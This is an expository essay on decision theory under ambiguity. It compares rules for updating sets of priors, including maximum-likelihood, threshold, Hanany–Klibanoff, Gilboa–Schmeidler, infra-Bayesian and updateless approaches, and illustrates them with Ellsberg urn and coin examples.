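D(P‖Q) is the *relative entropy*, the average under P of the logarithm of P(s)/Q(s). A smaller θ makes the agent more cautious. Relative entropy is the sum of two parts: the relative entropy between the two distributions' event probabilities, and the average relative entropy between their conditional probabilities within each event. The agent can therefore solve the minimisation backwards, applying Bayes' rule to Q and keeping θ fixed, whatever order the information arrives in. If the agent instead considers only distributions within a fixed relative entropy of Q and applies no penalty, the set is generally not rectangular. Riedel and colleagues note that Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini showed in 2006 which other penalties allow recursion.

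The minimisation has an exact solution,

V(f) = −θ · ln E_Q[e^(−u(f)/θ)],

so the agent ranks acts as if it maximised expected utility under Q with a more cautious utility function. If Q gives each of the urn's colours a probability of 1/3 and θ = 1, a bet on any one colour is worth about 0.24 and a bet on any two about 0.55. The agent would rather have a separate lottery with a known 1/3 chance of winning, which it values at 1/3, than a bet on any of the colours. But it cannot have both of Ellsberg's preferences within the urn, because it ranks bets with the same prizes just as an agent with the single prior Q would.

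## Can the agent keep only some of its priors after an observation?

The rectangular hull makes planning and updating consistent by adding priors before the observation. An agent can instead discard some priors after the observation and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. The best-known rules for this discard the priors that gave the observation a low probability. They let the agent learn which priors to trust, but they do not stop it from abandoning its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff found rules that keep the agent to its plan, but its beliefs then depend on that plan and on the options it turned down.

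### Keeping the priors that predicted the observation best

*Maximum-likelihood updating* keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized it in 1993 for a special class of sets of priors. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + b, which is highest when b = 2/3. The agent keeps only that prior, so it gives black a probability of 2/3 and bets on black.

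If a yellow ball pays 1, the agent planned to bet on black, and it still does. If a yellow ball pays 0, it planned to bet on red, because red was worth 1/3 beforehand and black was worth 0, but it now bets on black instead. In that case, a sophisticated agent would pay up to 1/3 not to hear the report. Under prior-by-prior updating, the agent keeps its plan when yellow pays 0 but abandons it when yellow pays 1.

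Maximum-likelihood updating does better in Grünwald and Halpern's example with two distributions. After a signal that had a probability of 99% under one distribution and 1% under the other, the agent discards the second distribution and keeps its original prediction. But very weak evidence is also enough for the agent to discard a prior. For example, under a prior with b = 0.6, "not yellow" had a probability of 14/15, yet the agent drops that prior for one under which the probability was 1.

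The rule does not prevent dilation in the two-coin example. Each message has a probability of 1/2 under every prior, so the agent discards no priors.

*Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) describes a stranger effect. Two urns each hold a white ball, a black ball and a third ball that may be either colour. A fair coin determined the third ball's colour in the risky urn. The agent knows nothing about how the colour was chosen in the ambiguous urn, so its priors give black every probability from 0 to 1. A bet pays 1 if the next ball drawn is black. It is worth 1/2 on the risky urn and 1/3 on the ambiguous one, so the agent prefers the risky urn.

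Someone now draws a ball from each urn, shows that both are black, and puts them back. For the risky urn, the probability that the third ball is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a new bet on black is worth 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, the prior that gave the draw the highest probability is the one that assigns probability 1 to the third ball being black. The agent keeps only that prior and values the bet at 2/3. It now prefers the ambiguous urn, although it has seen the same evidence from both.

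The agent still evaluates each bet by its worst case, and it has no earlier plan to contradict, since each bet concerns only the next draw. Heyen attributes the switch to the selection of extreme priors. A black draw is modest evidence that the urn holds two black balls rather than one, since it is only twice as likely with two. Yet the agent becomes certain, because its set happened to include a prior with that certainty from the start.

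### A threshold between the extremes

Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a less drastic test. After an event E, the agent keeps a prior P if

P(E) ≥ ρ · max over Q in C of Q(E),

and applies Bayes' rule to the priors that pass. The threshold ρ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from event to event. With ρ = 0 the agent keeps every prior, and with ρ = 1 it uses maximum-likelihood updating.

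In Kovach's opening example, an investor consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay level or shrink. She then learns that it is not growing, which the experts had given probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she would listen only to the third expert, although the second was nearly as accurate. With a threshold of, say, 0.8, she keeps the second and drops the first. Dropping the first doesn't change her range of opinion, because the first two experts agree that, without growth, the economy is four times as likely to stay level as to shrink. Discarding a prior changes the range only if its conditional probabilities fall outside the range spanned by the remaining priors.

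In the 90-ball urn, an agent that observes "not yellow" keeps the priors with b ≥ ρ − 1/3. The bet on red is still worth 1/3. When ρ is above 1/3, the bet on black is worth 1 − 1/(3ρ), which is more than 1/3 if ρ is above 1/2. An agent with a threshold below 1/2 therefore bets on red in both versions of the problem, and one with a threshold above 1/2 bets on black in both. The threshold determines which of its two plans the agent abandons.

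An intermediate threshold can also produce a preference that neither extreme does. In another of Kovach's examples, a ball is red, blue or yellow, and the agent learns that it is not yellow. The probability of red is anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4 under prior-by-prior updating and exactly 1/2 under maximum-likelihood updating, so under either rule the agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. With a threshold of 1/2, the range becomes 3/10 to 3/4, and the agent strictly prefers to bet on red.

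A threshold does not remove Heyen's problem either. He uses a threshold of 4/5 and adds an agent with a narrower set of priors, in which the third ball in the ambiguous urn is black with a probability from 1/4 to 3/4. A bet on black then has these values:

| | Risky urn | Ambiguous urn, full range | Ambiguous urn, narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any draw | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| After one black ball from each urn | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 11/21 ≈ 0.52 |

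The agent with the full range starts out more cautious than the agent with the narrower range but ends up bolder. A threshold below 3/4 would prevent the switch to the ambiguous urn after one draw, but Heyen proves that every threshold above 0 fails in some similar example. He uses urns with more possible compositions and a long run of black draws. An even-handed prior gives this run a much lower probability than a prior that is certain of the blackest composition, so the agent discards the even-handed prior.

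Heyen recommends prior-by-prior updating instead, under which an agent that starts with a wider set always ends with one at least as wide. In his example, however, the full range of priors includes one that assigns probability 1 to the third ball being white, and no number of black draws can change it. The agent would always value the bet on the ambiguous urn at 1/3, so Heyen advises leaving such priors out of the original set.

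The order of the evidence can also matter under Kovach's rule. Suppose four states have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β and 1/4 − β, where β lies between 0 and 1/8, and the agent uses maximum-likelihood updating. If it first learns that the fourth state is false, it keeps only β = 1/8. If it then learns that the third state is also false, it gives the first state a probability of 2/3. If it learns both facts at once, it keeps only β = 0 and gives the first state a probability of 1/2. Kovach calls this a primacy effect, because the agent cannot recover priors that it discarded early. Epstein and Schneider's 2007 model of learning, which uses a fixed threshold, avoids this effect because the agent returns to the original set of priors after each observation.

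Kovach accepts that his agent will sometimes reverse its plans, but argues that it can defend this because it has learned from the observation which priors to trust. This defence is reasonable when the discarded priors predicted the observation badly. It is weaker in the urn example, where an agent with a threshold of 0.9 discards b = 1/2 even though that prior gave "not yellow" a probability of 5/6.

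### Keeping the priors that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff select priors by a different test. Their rules take four inputs: the agent's original preferences (its utilities and its set of priors C), the event E it has learned, the set of feasible acts, and the act g it chose from that set before learning E. Every prior in C must give E a positive probability. The agent then proceeds as follows.

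1. It lists the feasible acts that pay the same as g outside E. These are the alternatives still open to it.
2. It finds the priors in C under which g has at least as high an expected utility as every act on the list. Call these the supporting priors.
3. It picks a supporting prior r, applies Bayes' rule to it, and calculates the expected utility of g given E.
4. It may also keep any other prior in C that gives g at least as high an expected utility given E, as long as the updated set remains closed and convex.

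The agent will then carry out g. By step 4, r is the worst retained prior for g. For any alternative f on the list,

min E[f | E] ≤ E_r[f | E] ≤ E_r[g | E] = min E[g | E],

where each minimum is over the retained priors. The middle inequality holds because r supports g and the two acts differ only within E. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that these are the only dynamically consistent rules that apply Bayes' rule to some of the original priors. They also prove that a supporting prior always exists if the feasible set is convex, which it will be if the agent can randomise between its options. (A least favourable prior, against which the max-min plan is an ordinary Bayesian optimum, will always do.)

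When yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on black. This plan is worth 2/3 under every prior, while betting on red is worth 1 − b, so the priors that support the plan are those with b of at least 1/3. An agent that discards as few priors as possible therefore keeps every prior with b from 1/3 to 2/3. Given "not yellow", the bet on black wins with probability 3b/(1 + 3b), which is 1/2 at b = 1/3 and rises with b. The agent's worst-case chance of winning is thus 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so it bets on black as planned.

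If the agent cannot randomise, it can keep more priors and still carry out its plan to bet on black. The bet on red is worth 1/3 because of the prior with b = 2/3, so black only has to be worth 1/3 as well, and discarding every b below 1/6 is enough for that. But if the agent keeps b from 1/6 upwards and then finds that it can toss a fair coin between red and black, it would abandon its plan, because the coin toss wins with probability 1/2 whatever b is, while black is worth only 1/3. The bound of 1/6 also fails the formal test, because the worst retained prior for black is b = 1/6, and red is the better bet under that prior. Hanany and Klibanoff's theorem assumes a convex feasible set, so it gives the bound of 1/3 for this urn.

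At that bound, the agent strictly prefers black to the coin toss before the report but is indifferent between them afterward. It could restore the strict preference in this example by discarding a few more priors. But Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule of this general type can preserve strict preferences in every problem, or preserve the agent's full ranking of its feasible acts as well as its choice of the best one.

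If the set of priors is already rectangular, the agent discards none of them, so the rule that keeps as many priors as possible is the same as prior-by-prior updating.

### How options the agent never took change its beliefs

If yellow pays 0, the agent planned to bet on red, and the same procedure keeps the priors with b from 0 to 1/3. The sets kept in the two versions share only b = 1/3. An agent could keep only that prior in both versions, but this stops working once it can also take a safe payment of 3/5 after "not yellow". The table gives the largest sets that the agent can keep.

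| Payoff on yellow | Options after "not yellow" | Plan | Priors kept | Updated probability of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red, black | Red | b from 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 1 | Red, black | Black | b from 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 0 | Red, black, a sure 3/5 | Red | b from 0 to 2/9 | 0 to 2/5 |
| 1 | Red, black, a sure 3/5 | Black | b from 1/2 to 2/3 | 3/5 to 2/3 |

Two agents have the same priors, have heard the same report and hold the same bet on black. Yellow pays 1 for both, but only one of them could have taken the safe payment. Someone unexpectedly offers each of them a sure 0.55 for the bet. The agent that never had the safe option values the bet at 1/2 and accepts, while the other values it at 3/5 and refuses. Their beliefs about the ball differ because one of them had an option that it didn't take.

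These two agents could agree if both kept only the priors with b at least 1/2, but in general no rule for keeping priors can avoid depending on the agent's options. Suppose that after learning "not yellow" the agent can keep its bet on black or trade at a fixed rate, exchanging each claim on black for t claims on red, or the reverse. For any t between 0 and 2, the best plan before the observation is not to trade. After the observation, the agent is content not to trade in either direction only if its worst-case odds of black against red are exactly t to 1, so the lowest value of b it keeps must be t/3. That is 1/6 when t is 1/2 and 1/2 when t is 3/2, so the agent must keep different priors at the two rates even though its plan is the same.

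Hanany and Klibanoff prove the general result and attribute it to a kink in max-min preferences. The worst prior for a plan can change abruptly when the agent alters the plan slightly in one direction or the other, so the same plan can be best against options with very different terms of trade. The dependence on the available options is limited, because the agent can ignore any option that never pays more than another feasible option in the states that remain possible, and pays less in at least one of them.

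Agents with identical options can also come to disagree. Hanany and Klibanoff describe an agent that is indifferent between several plans and then learns that one of two states is true. The rule leaves the first state with a probability between 0.125 and 0.6 if the agent had picked one plan, and between 0.6 and about 0.78 if it had picked another. To make its beliefs independent of how it broke the tie, the agent would have to assign the first state a probability of exactly 0.6 and give up all its ambiguity.

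### The same idea with weights on the priors

In a later paper, Hanany and Klibanoff extend the approach to almost any ambiguity-averse rule, including the smooth ambiguity model. The agent does not need to discard priors in this model, because it can adjust their weights w(P) instead. After E, the new weight is proportional to

w(P) · P(E) · φ′(E_P[u(g)]) / φ′(E_P[u(g) | E]).

The first two factors are Bayes' rule. The ratio of slopes gives extra weight to priors under which learning E improves the prospects of the chosen act g. Among rules that multiply the Bayesian weights by a factor that does not depend on w, only this one is always dynamically consistent. The update depends on the plan but not on the rejected options, because a smooth rule has no kinks. The order in which the agent learns things makes no difference.

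In one of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, an urn holds 90 balls, and the agent gives equal weight to 20 of them being black and to 40 being black. When the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, Bayes' rule lowers the weight on 20 black balls to 0.42. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the weight is 0.46 if the agent had planned to bet on red and 0.38 if it had planned to bet on black. These small adjustments are enough to keep the agent to either plan.

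### Learning, or a record of the plan?

The updated probabilities reflect some learning, since the agent stops giving yellow any probability and applies Bayes' rule to every prior it keeps. But the agent can discard the priors that the evidence most supports. When yellow pays 0, it hears "not yellow" and discards every b above 1/3, although those priors made the report most probable.

In the two-coin example, the agent planned to pay 0.4 for a ticket on heads whichever message it received. If it learns that the coins match, the ticket wins with probability β, so Hanany and Klibanoff's rule keeps only the values of β from 0.4 to 1. If it learns that the coins differ, the rule keeps only the values from 0 to 0.6. The agent rules out some values even though neither message carries any information about β. Which values it rules out depends on what it must believe to buy the ticket.

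Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge this, describing dynamic consistency as a form of rationalisation in which updated preferences support earlier choices. In their later paper, they suggest that the smooth rule might capture a psychological tendency to adjust beliefs to fit past decisions. Their main defence is that an agent choosing an update rule in advance would want a dynamically consistent one, because no other kind does better by the agent's original standards. With such a rule, the agent bets on black when yellow pays 1, buys the ticket in the two-coin example, and has no reason to pay to avoid free information.

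This defence justifies what the agent does, but it gives less support to the agent's revised beliefs. McClennen's resolute agent would also bet on black and buy the ticket, because that was the plan, and it could keep all its priors. Hanany and Klibanoff see it as an advantage of their approach that the agent never has to act against its current preferences to carry out the plan. The revised beliefs affect behaviour only when the agent meets a choice that its plan did not cover, such as the offer of 0.55 for the bet on black. The argument from planning does not apply to that choice, and the agent would make it using priors that it had selected for a different purpose.

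## Can the agent carry forward the value of outcomes that did not occur?

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keep the agent to its plan by discarding priors, sometimes the ones the evidence favours. An agent can instead keep every prior and, when it chooses after an observation, add in what its plan would have earned under the observations that did not occur. In the urn example, an agent told that the ball is not yellow would still count the payoff on yellow, and so would bet as it had planned.

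### Fixing the payoff outside the event

Gilboa and Schmeidler studied rules of this general form in 1993. As Pires describes their approach, an update rule must leave preferences unchanged if the agent learns nothing, and it must satisfy consequentialism, meaning that preferences after an event E depend only on what happens in E. They construct a rule by fixing an act h. After E, the agent prefers f to f′ exactly when it preferred fEh to f′Eh beforehand, where fEh gives the outcome of f if E occurs and the outcome of h if it does not.

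A max-min agent's ranking depends on h, while an agent with a single prior gets the same ranking from every h. After learning "not yellow", the max-min agent bets on red if h pays 0 on yellow and on black if h pays 1 on yellow.

Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for letting h be the best possible outcome. The agent then judges its options as if it would have received the best prize had E not occurred, so its preferences reflect disappointment that E occurred. They thought this pessimism suited an agent that dislikes ambiguity. (Gilboa had used the worst outcome instead in a 1989 paper.) Their main result is that the best-outcome rule is the same as maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that gave E the highest probability. It also matches the Dempster–Shafer rule, an older method of conditioning non-additive beliefs.

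The result requires the agent's preferences to have a second form besides max-min, known as *Choquet expected utility*. Here the agent gives each event A a number ν(A), and the numbers for two events that cannot both happen need not add up to the number for "one or the other". It values an act by starting from the lowest utility and adding each further step up in utility, multiplied by the number for the event that the act pays at least that much. Preferences have both forms when C contains every distribution that gives each event at least its number, and the numbers satisfy

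ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ ν(A or B) + ν(A and B).

The priors for Ellsberg's urn qualify. Their lowest probabilities are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 0 for yellow, 2/3 for "black or yellow", and 1/3 each for "red or black" and "red or yellow".

For sets of this kind, if several events are nested one inside another, a single prior gives all of them their lowest probabilities. An act that yields the best outcome outside E has its highest value there, so "not E" can be the innermost event in the nest. Some worst prior for the act therefore gives "not E" its lowest probability and E its highest, which makes it a maximum-likelihood prior.

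Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, uses a three-state example to show that the link does not hold for other sets of priors. The set contains three distributions and all their mixtures. One distribution splits the probability equally between the first and third states, another splits it equally between the second and third, and the last is uniform. The agent learns that the third state is false. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the uniform distribution, so a bet on the first state is as good as a sure 1/2. If both options would have paid 1 in the third state, then before the agent learns this, the bet is worth 1/2, its minimum expected value, which occurs at the distribution that rules out the first state. The sure payment is worth 2/3, with its minimum at the uniform distribution. An agent that uses the best-outcome rule would give up the bet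 for any sure payment above 1/4.

No distribution in Cheng's set gives both "third" and "first or third" their lowest probabilities. Raising the payoff on the third state to 2 or more would restore the link for this bet, because the maximum-likelihood prior would again be a worst prior. Cheng allows unbounded utility and gives the first characterisation of maximum-likelihood updating for max-min preferences in general.

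None of these rules makes the agent consistent in the urn, because an agent with a fixed h makes the same choice whether yellow pays 0 or 1.

### Using the plan's own payoffs

The agent will keep to its plan if h is what the plan would have yielded. Hanany and Klibanoff trace this rule to Machina's 1989 work on lotteries with known odds and to a 1992 paper by Machina and David Schmeidler, which adapted it to events without known odds. Under this rule, an agent that has chosen plan g and then learns E prefers f to f′ exactly when it preferred fEg to f′Eg beforehand. If g was the best plan, the agent cannot now prefer a plan that differs from g only within E.

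Hanany and Klibanoff do not adopt the rule, because they require the updated preferences to have the max-min form, represented by an ordinary set of probability distributions. They show that no update rule can meet both demands in every problem.

In the urn example, the problem is that mixing two options with the same payment turns indifference into a strict preference. Let β be the probability of black, and let yellow pay 1/2. The agent is indifferent between a bet on red after "not yellow" and a sure 1/3 after "not yellow", because each plan has a minimum value of 1/3, reached at β = 2/3. If each option is mixed half and half with a sure payment of 1, the bet pays 1 on red and 1/2 on black, and the sure payment becomes 2/3. With yellow still paying 1/2, the plan with the bet is worth 2/3 under every prior, while the plan with the sure payment falls to 5/9 at β = 0, so the agent now strictly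 prefers the bet.

This violates certainty-independence, which every max-min preference satisfies. A payment that is certain after the report is uncertain before it, because the agent receives it only if the ball is not yellow. The payment can therefore act as a hedge, and a set of probability distributions over red and black cannot represent this hedging effect.

### A belief with two parts

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who work on the mathematical theory of AI agents, arrived at the same rule in 2020 but changed the form of the belief, in a framework they called infra-Bayesianism. Posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, they explain the change with a coin example in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments but doesn't have probabilities for which one. In the first, it gets 1 if it names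 the side that is showing and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin shows tails, it gets 1/2 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in the first environment and does no harm in the second. Doing so contributes 1/2 to the agent's expected utility in the first environment and 1/4 in the second. The table adds these amounts to what each answer earns when the coin shows heads.

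| Answer when the coin shows heads | First environment | Second environment | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 + 1/4 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 1/2 |

An agent that has seen heads and considers only the heads branch finds the two answers tied, since each wins in one environment and loses in the other. If it adds the value from the tails branch, it says "tails", as the best plan requires. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only plans that do not randomise. The better answer also depends on what the agent would have done on tails. If it would have mistakenly said "heads" there, the amounts to add are 0 and 1/4, and "heads" becomes the better answer after heads.

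In their framework, a belief is a set B of pairs (m, b). The first part, m, is a *measure*, which gives each state a weight as a probability distribution does, except that the weights need not sum to one. The second part, b, is a number that is at least zero. With utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1, the value of a payoff function f is

E_B(f) = min over (m, b) in B of [ m(f) + b ], where m(f) = Σₛ m(s) · f(s).

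An ordinary set of priors C is the special case in which every pair has the form (P, 0).

Now the agent makes an observation. Let L be 1 in the states that fit the observation and 0 in the others, and let g be what the plan pays in those other states. The update changes each pair as follows:

(m, b) → (L·m, b + m((1 − L)·g)).

The agent restricts the measure to the states that remain possible. It does not rescale the remaining weights, so their sum still reflects how probable each prior made the observation. It then adds what the plan would have earned in the excluded states to b.

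Dynamic consistency follows in two lines. For any payoff function f and any pair,

(L·m)(f) + b + m((1 − L)·g) = m(L·f + (1 − L)·g) + b.

When the agent takes the minimum over all pairs, the value of f after the observation equals the earlier value of the whole plan that yields f if the observation occurs and g if it does not. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options as it ranked the corresponding plans. The proof also works if L(s) lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability that state s would produce the observation. It assumes that the pairs do not depend on the agent's policy, an assumption that fails in prediction problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker.

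These raw values do not yet behave like an average of payoffs. To normalise them, the agent subtracts the value it would get if f paid 0 throughout the remaining states, and divides by the difference between that value and the one it would get if f paid 1 throughout:

E(f | L, g) = [ E_B(L·f + (1 − L)·g) − E_B((1 − L)·g) ] / [ E_B(L + (1 − L)·g) − E_B((1 − L)·g) ].

Every option undergoes the same subtraction and the same division, so the ranking does not change.

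With a single prior P, the expected utility of the plan is the sum of a part from L and a part from outside it. The outside part, P((1 − L)·g), appears in every term and cancels, which leaves the conditional expectation P(L·f)/P(L). For a prior with β = 1/4, a bet on red has a raw value of 1/3 plus 5/12 of whatever yellow pays. Subtracting the yellow part and dividing by 7/12 gives 4/7, the same value as under Bayes' rule. The payoff on yellow matters to a max-min agent because the minimum of a sum is not generally the sum of the minima.

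An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set of pairs that assigns the value 0 to a payoff of 0 everywhere and the value 1 to a payoff of 1 everywhere. It also contains every pair that could be added without lowering the value of any payoff function. Some of these extra pairs include negative weights, but the agent never needs them to find a minimum. Because the set contains every such pair, any two different infradistributions assign different values to some payoff function.

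Kosoy and Appel also prove the converse, that the values determine the set. A way of assigning values comes from exactly one infradistribution if it is suitably continuous, never falls when payoffs rise, gives constant payoffs of 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1, and values a mixture of two payoff functions at least as highly as the average of their separate values. For a single probability distribution, a mixture is worth exactly that average. The conditions do not include certainty-independence, so a sure 1/2 need not have the value 1/2. When yellow pays 1/2, for example, the normalised value of a sure 1/2 after "not yellow" is 3/4.

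### The urn with off-branch values

Before the report, each prior over the urn gives weight 1/3 to red, β to black and 2/3 − β to yellow, with b = 0. After the report "not yellow", the agent leaves the weights on red and black unchanged. It sets b to 2/3 − β if yellow pays 1 and keeps it at 0 if yellow pays 0.

| Option after "not yellow" | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 − β, at worst 1/3 | 1/3 for every β |
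| Black | 2/3 for every β | β, at worst 0 |
| A sure 3/5 | 13/15 − 2β/5, at worst 3/5 | 1/5 + 3β/5, at worst 1/5 |

The agent bets on black in the first case and on red in the second, so it follows the best plan both times. It has the same evidence, priors and options in both cases. Only the payoff on a yellow ball differs, and the agent knows that the ball is not yellow. Letting that payoff affect its bet keeps the agent consistent but violates consequentialism.

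The rule handles the safe payment without discarding priors, and the options the agent turned down don't affect the update. The two agents that disagreed about an unexpected offer of 0.55 under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule would now both refuse it, since the bet on black is worth 2/3.

The agent also follows its plan in the two-coin example. It planned to pay 0.4 for a ticket on heads whichever message arrived, and it then learns that the coins match. Buying completes the hedge and is worth 0.1 whatever the second coin's bias. Refusing would leave it with only the half of the plan that applies when the coins differ, which is worth −0.2 if the second coin always lands heads. So the agent buys the ticket, without having to rule out any bias for the second coin.

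In Grünwald and Halpern's example with two distributions, the unscaled weights are much of the reason the agent keeps its prediction after a signal that was 99% likely under the first distribution and 1% likely under the second. Switching the prediction from 1 to 0 would lower the plan's value under the first distribution from about 0.98 to 0.01, but raise its value under the second only from about 0.98 to 0.99.

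The agent's behaviour is harder to accept when yellow pays 0 and someone offers it a sure payment in place of its bet on red. After "not yellow", the agent would refuse 0.99, even though the chance that the ball is red could be as low as 1/3. It refuses because, from the earlier standpoint, a payment of 0.99 that arrives only if the ball is not yellow is worth 0.33 when 60 balls are yellow, slightly less than the 1/3 that the bet guarantees. The max-min rule already ranked the two plans this way before the report, so the update did not cause the refusal. An agent that updates prior by prior would accept anything above 1/3, which seems the better judgement about the ball actually drawn.

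Normalisation fails when nothing the agent does after the observation can change its worst case. Suppose the agent gets nothing unless the ball is yellow, and on hearing "yellow" it may take either 1 or 0. Both plans are worth 0 beforehand, because there may be no yellow balls. The formula therefore divides by 0, and the unnormalised values are equal, so an agent that knows the ball is yellow has no reason to prefer 1 to 0. Kosoy and Appel compare the failure to conditioning on an event of probability zero.

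The problem is smaller if the agent assigns probabilities to several infradistributions. After an observation, the agent updates each one separately and multiplies its probability by the divisor from the normalisation, which replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A hypothesis drops out if the payoff after the observation makes no difference to its worst-case expected value. If the agent gives probability 1/2 to Ellsberg's urn and 1/2 to an urn with 30 balls of each colour, then after "yellow" it uses only the second hypothesis and takes the payoff of 1.

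The divisor measures how much the agent has at stake after the observation, and it can differ considerably from a probability. In the same mixture, suppose the agent is told that the ball is not yellow. If yellow pays 0, the divisors are 1/3 for Ellsberg's urn and 2/3 for the known one, so the probability of Ellsberg's urn falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If yellow pays 1, the divisors are 1 and 2/3, and the probability rises to 3/5. The direction of the change depends on what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow, so these probabilities shouldn't be taken as a measure of what it has learned about the urns.

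### Was the rule new?

In 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa reported that they "could find no good update rule" for a set of environments, so they went beyond such sets. They added extra data that made a dynamically consistent update possible. They acknowledged that others had already worked with sets of distributions, but counted this addition among the innovations they had not found elsewhere.

Kosoy now says that the correct update rule was already in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper, which treats beliefs as rankings of actions and does not use pairs or infradistributions, but reaches an equivalent result. She thinks the main novelty is combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. She still thinks the newer formulation of the rule has some advantages, but she doubts that a good update rule was strictly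 necessary and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice.

Her correction is right about the form of the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler rank f and f′ by comparing fEh with f′Eh, and the infra-Bayesian update does the same with g in place of h. The best-outcome rule is the case where g is 1 everywhere. But the 1993 paper holds h fixed and singles out the best outcome, which leaves the agent inconsistent when yellow pays 0. The agent is consistent if h is set equal to the plan's own payoffs, which Machina and Schmeidler had done a year earlier, on Hanany and Klibanoff's account.

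Kosoy and Appel added a way to represent the updated preferences as a belief. The earlier rule defines the new preferences in terms of the old ones, so the agent has to keep its original priors and reconstruct the whole plan every time it makes a choice. With pairs, the agent can choose using only its current belief, then update that belief again after the next observation.

### What the agent has to remember

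For each pair, the agent keeps one number, b, and adds to it as further observations rule out more states, so it does not need a separate record of every payoff it missed. If g stays the same, updating on two observations one after the other, in either order, gives the same belief as updating on both at once.

The agent also does not need to store every pair. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out that the raw update is linear and so creates no new corners in the set. They store only the corners that can determine a minimum. For the urn, two pairs are enough. When yellow pays 1, the pair for β = 0 has weights of 1/3 on red and 0 on black, with b = 2/3, and the pair for β = 2/3 has weights of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black, with b = 0. The number of corners can grow quickly in larger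 problems, since ten separate unknowns with two extreme values each can produce 1,024 corners.

Working out b may be harder than storing it. The agent has to know what it would have done under observations it never made, and what that would have earned under each prior. In Diffractor and Vanessa's coin example, an agent that has seen heads can't choose its answer until it knows what it would have said on tails. An agent that faces a decision without a plan must first make one for circumstances that can no longer arise. An agent that remembers its plan but not the off-branch values can still carry out the plan, as McClennen's resolute agent does. However, it can't evaluate an option that the plan didn't cover.

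An error in the remembered value can also change the agent's choice. If yellow would have paid 1 but the agent remembers it as 0, the agent bets on red. The plan it carries out then guarantees 1/3, while the best plan guarantees 2/3.

The agent can safely forget in some cases. If b is the same in every pair, it raises all values equally, so it does not affect the ranking. If the set of priors is rectangular and every prior gives the observation positive probability, the agent will choose as if it had updated prior by prior, even if b varies.

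## What happens if the agent never updates and follows its best plan?

The infra-Bayesian agent updates its belief after every observation in a way that keeps it preferring its original plan. An agent can get the same result without updating. It finds the plan with the highest value before it observes anything, then does what the plan prescribes after each observation. Updateless decision theory recommends this for an agent with a single prior, but the procedure also works with a set of priors.

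### Choosing a whole policy

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives a string X containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Dai treats the world as a computer program that calls S at one or more points. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it assigns probabilities to several. For each possible Y, it works out how each program would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

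The algorithm never applies Bayes' rule to its input X. Some programs never call S on X, and nothing in them depends on what S would return for X. These programs contribute the same utility whatever the agent chooses, so the agent can ignore them when comparing choices, without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

This first version chose an output for one input at a time, and in 2010 Dai found a problem that it could not reliably solve. A predictor called Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy picks option A or option B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they pick differently. The copies reason identically, so a copy that considers only its own number has no reason to favour either option, and both may pick A. Dai fixed this by comparing whole mappings from inputs to outputs. Two of the four possible mappings give the copies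 different options. Both copies settle on the same one of these, and each picks the option it gives for its own number.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised rule as a formula. The value of a mapping f is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate another expected utility. A later wiki article, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the theory in similar terms, as choosing the best mapping from observations to actions across a probability distribution of world-histories.

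Such a mapping is a plan in the sense used for the urn, except that M allows the plan itself to affect the world, for instance because someone predicted it.

An agent that recalculates its plan after each observation must break ties the same way every time. In the Rotterdam experiment, betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones was exactly as good as the reverse. An agent that chose the first plan after hearing "odd" and the second after hearing "even" would bet on blue either way, which could win on as few as two of the 200 cards.

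### Resolute choice

Philosophers already had a similar idea, the resolute agent, which McClennen defended in his 1990 book. Part of his argument was that sticking to a plan saves resources. The man who wants to leave the party at ten can pay someone to collect him, or he can save the money by leaving at ten because that was the plan. He values this saving both when he plans and when he acts, and McClennen wanted the plan to be defensible from both standpoints.

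An updateless agent follows its plan even if its later self would not find the plan defensible. It also does not need to have made the plan in advance. If it meets a situation it never considered, it asks which policy would have been best from its prior standpoint and acts on the answer.

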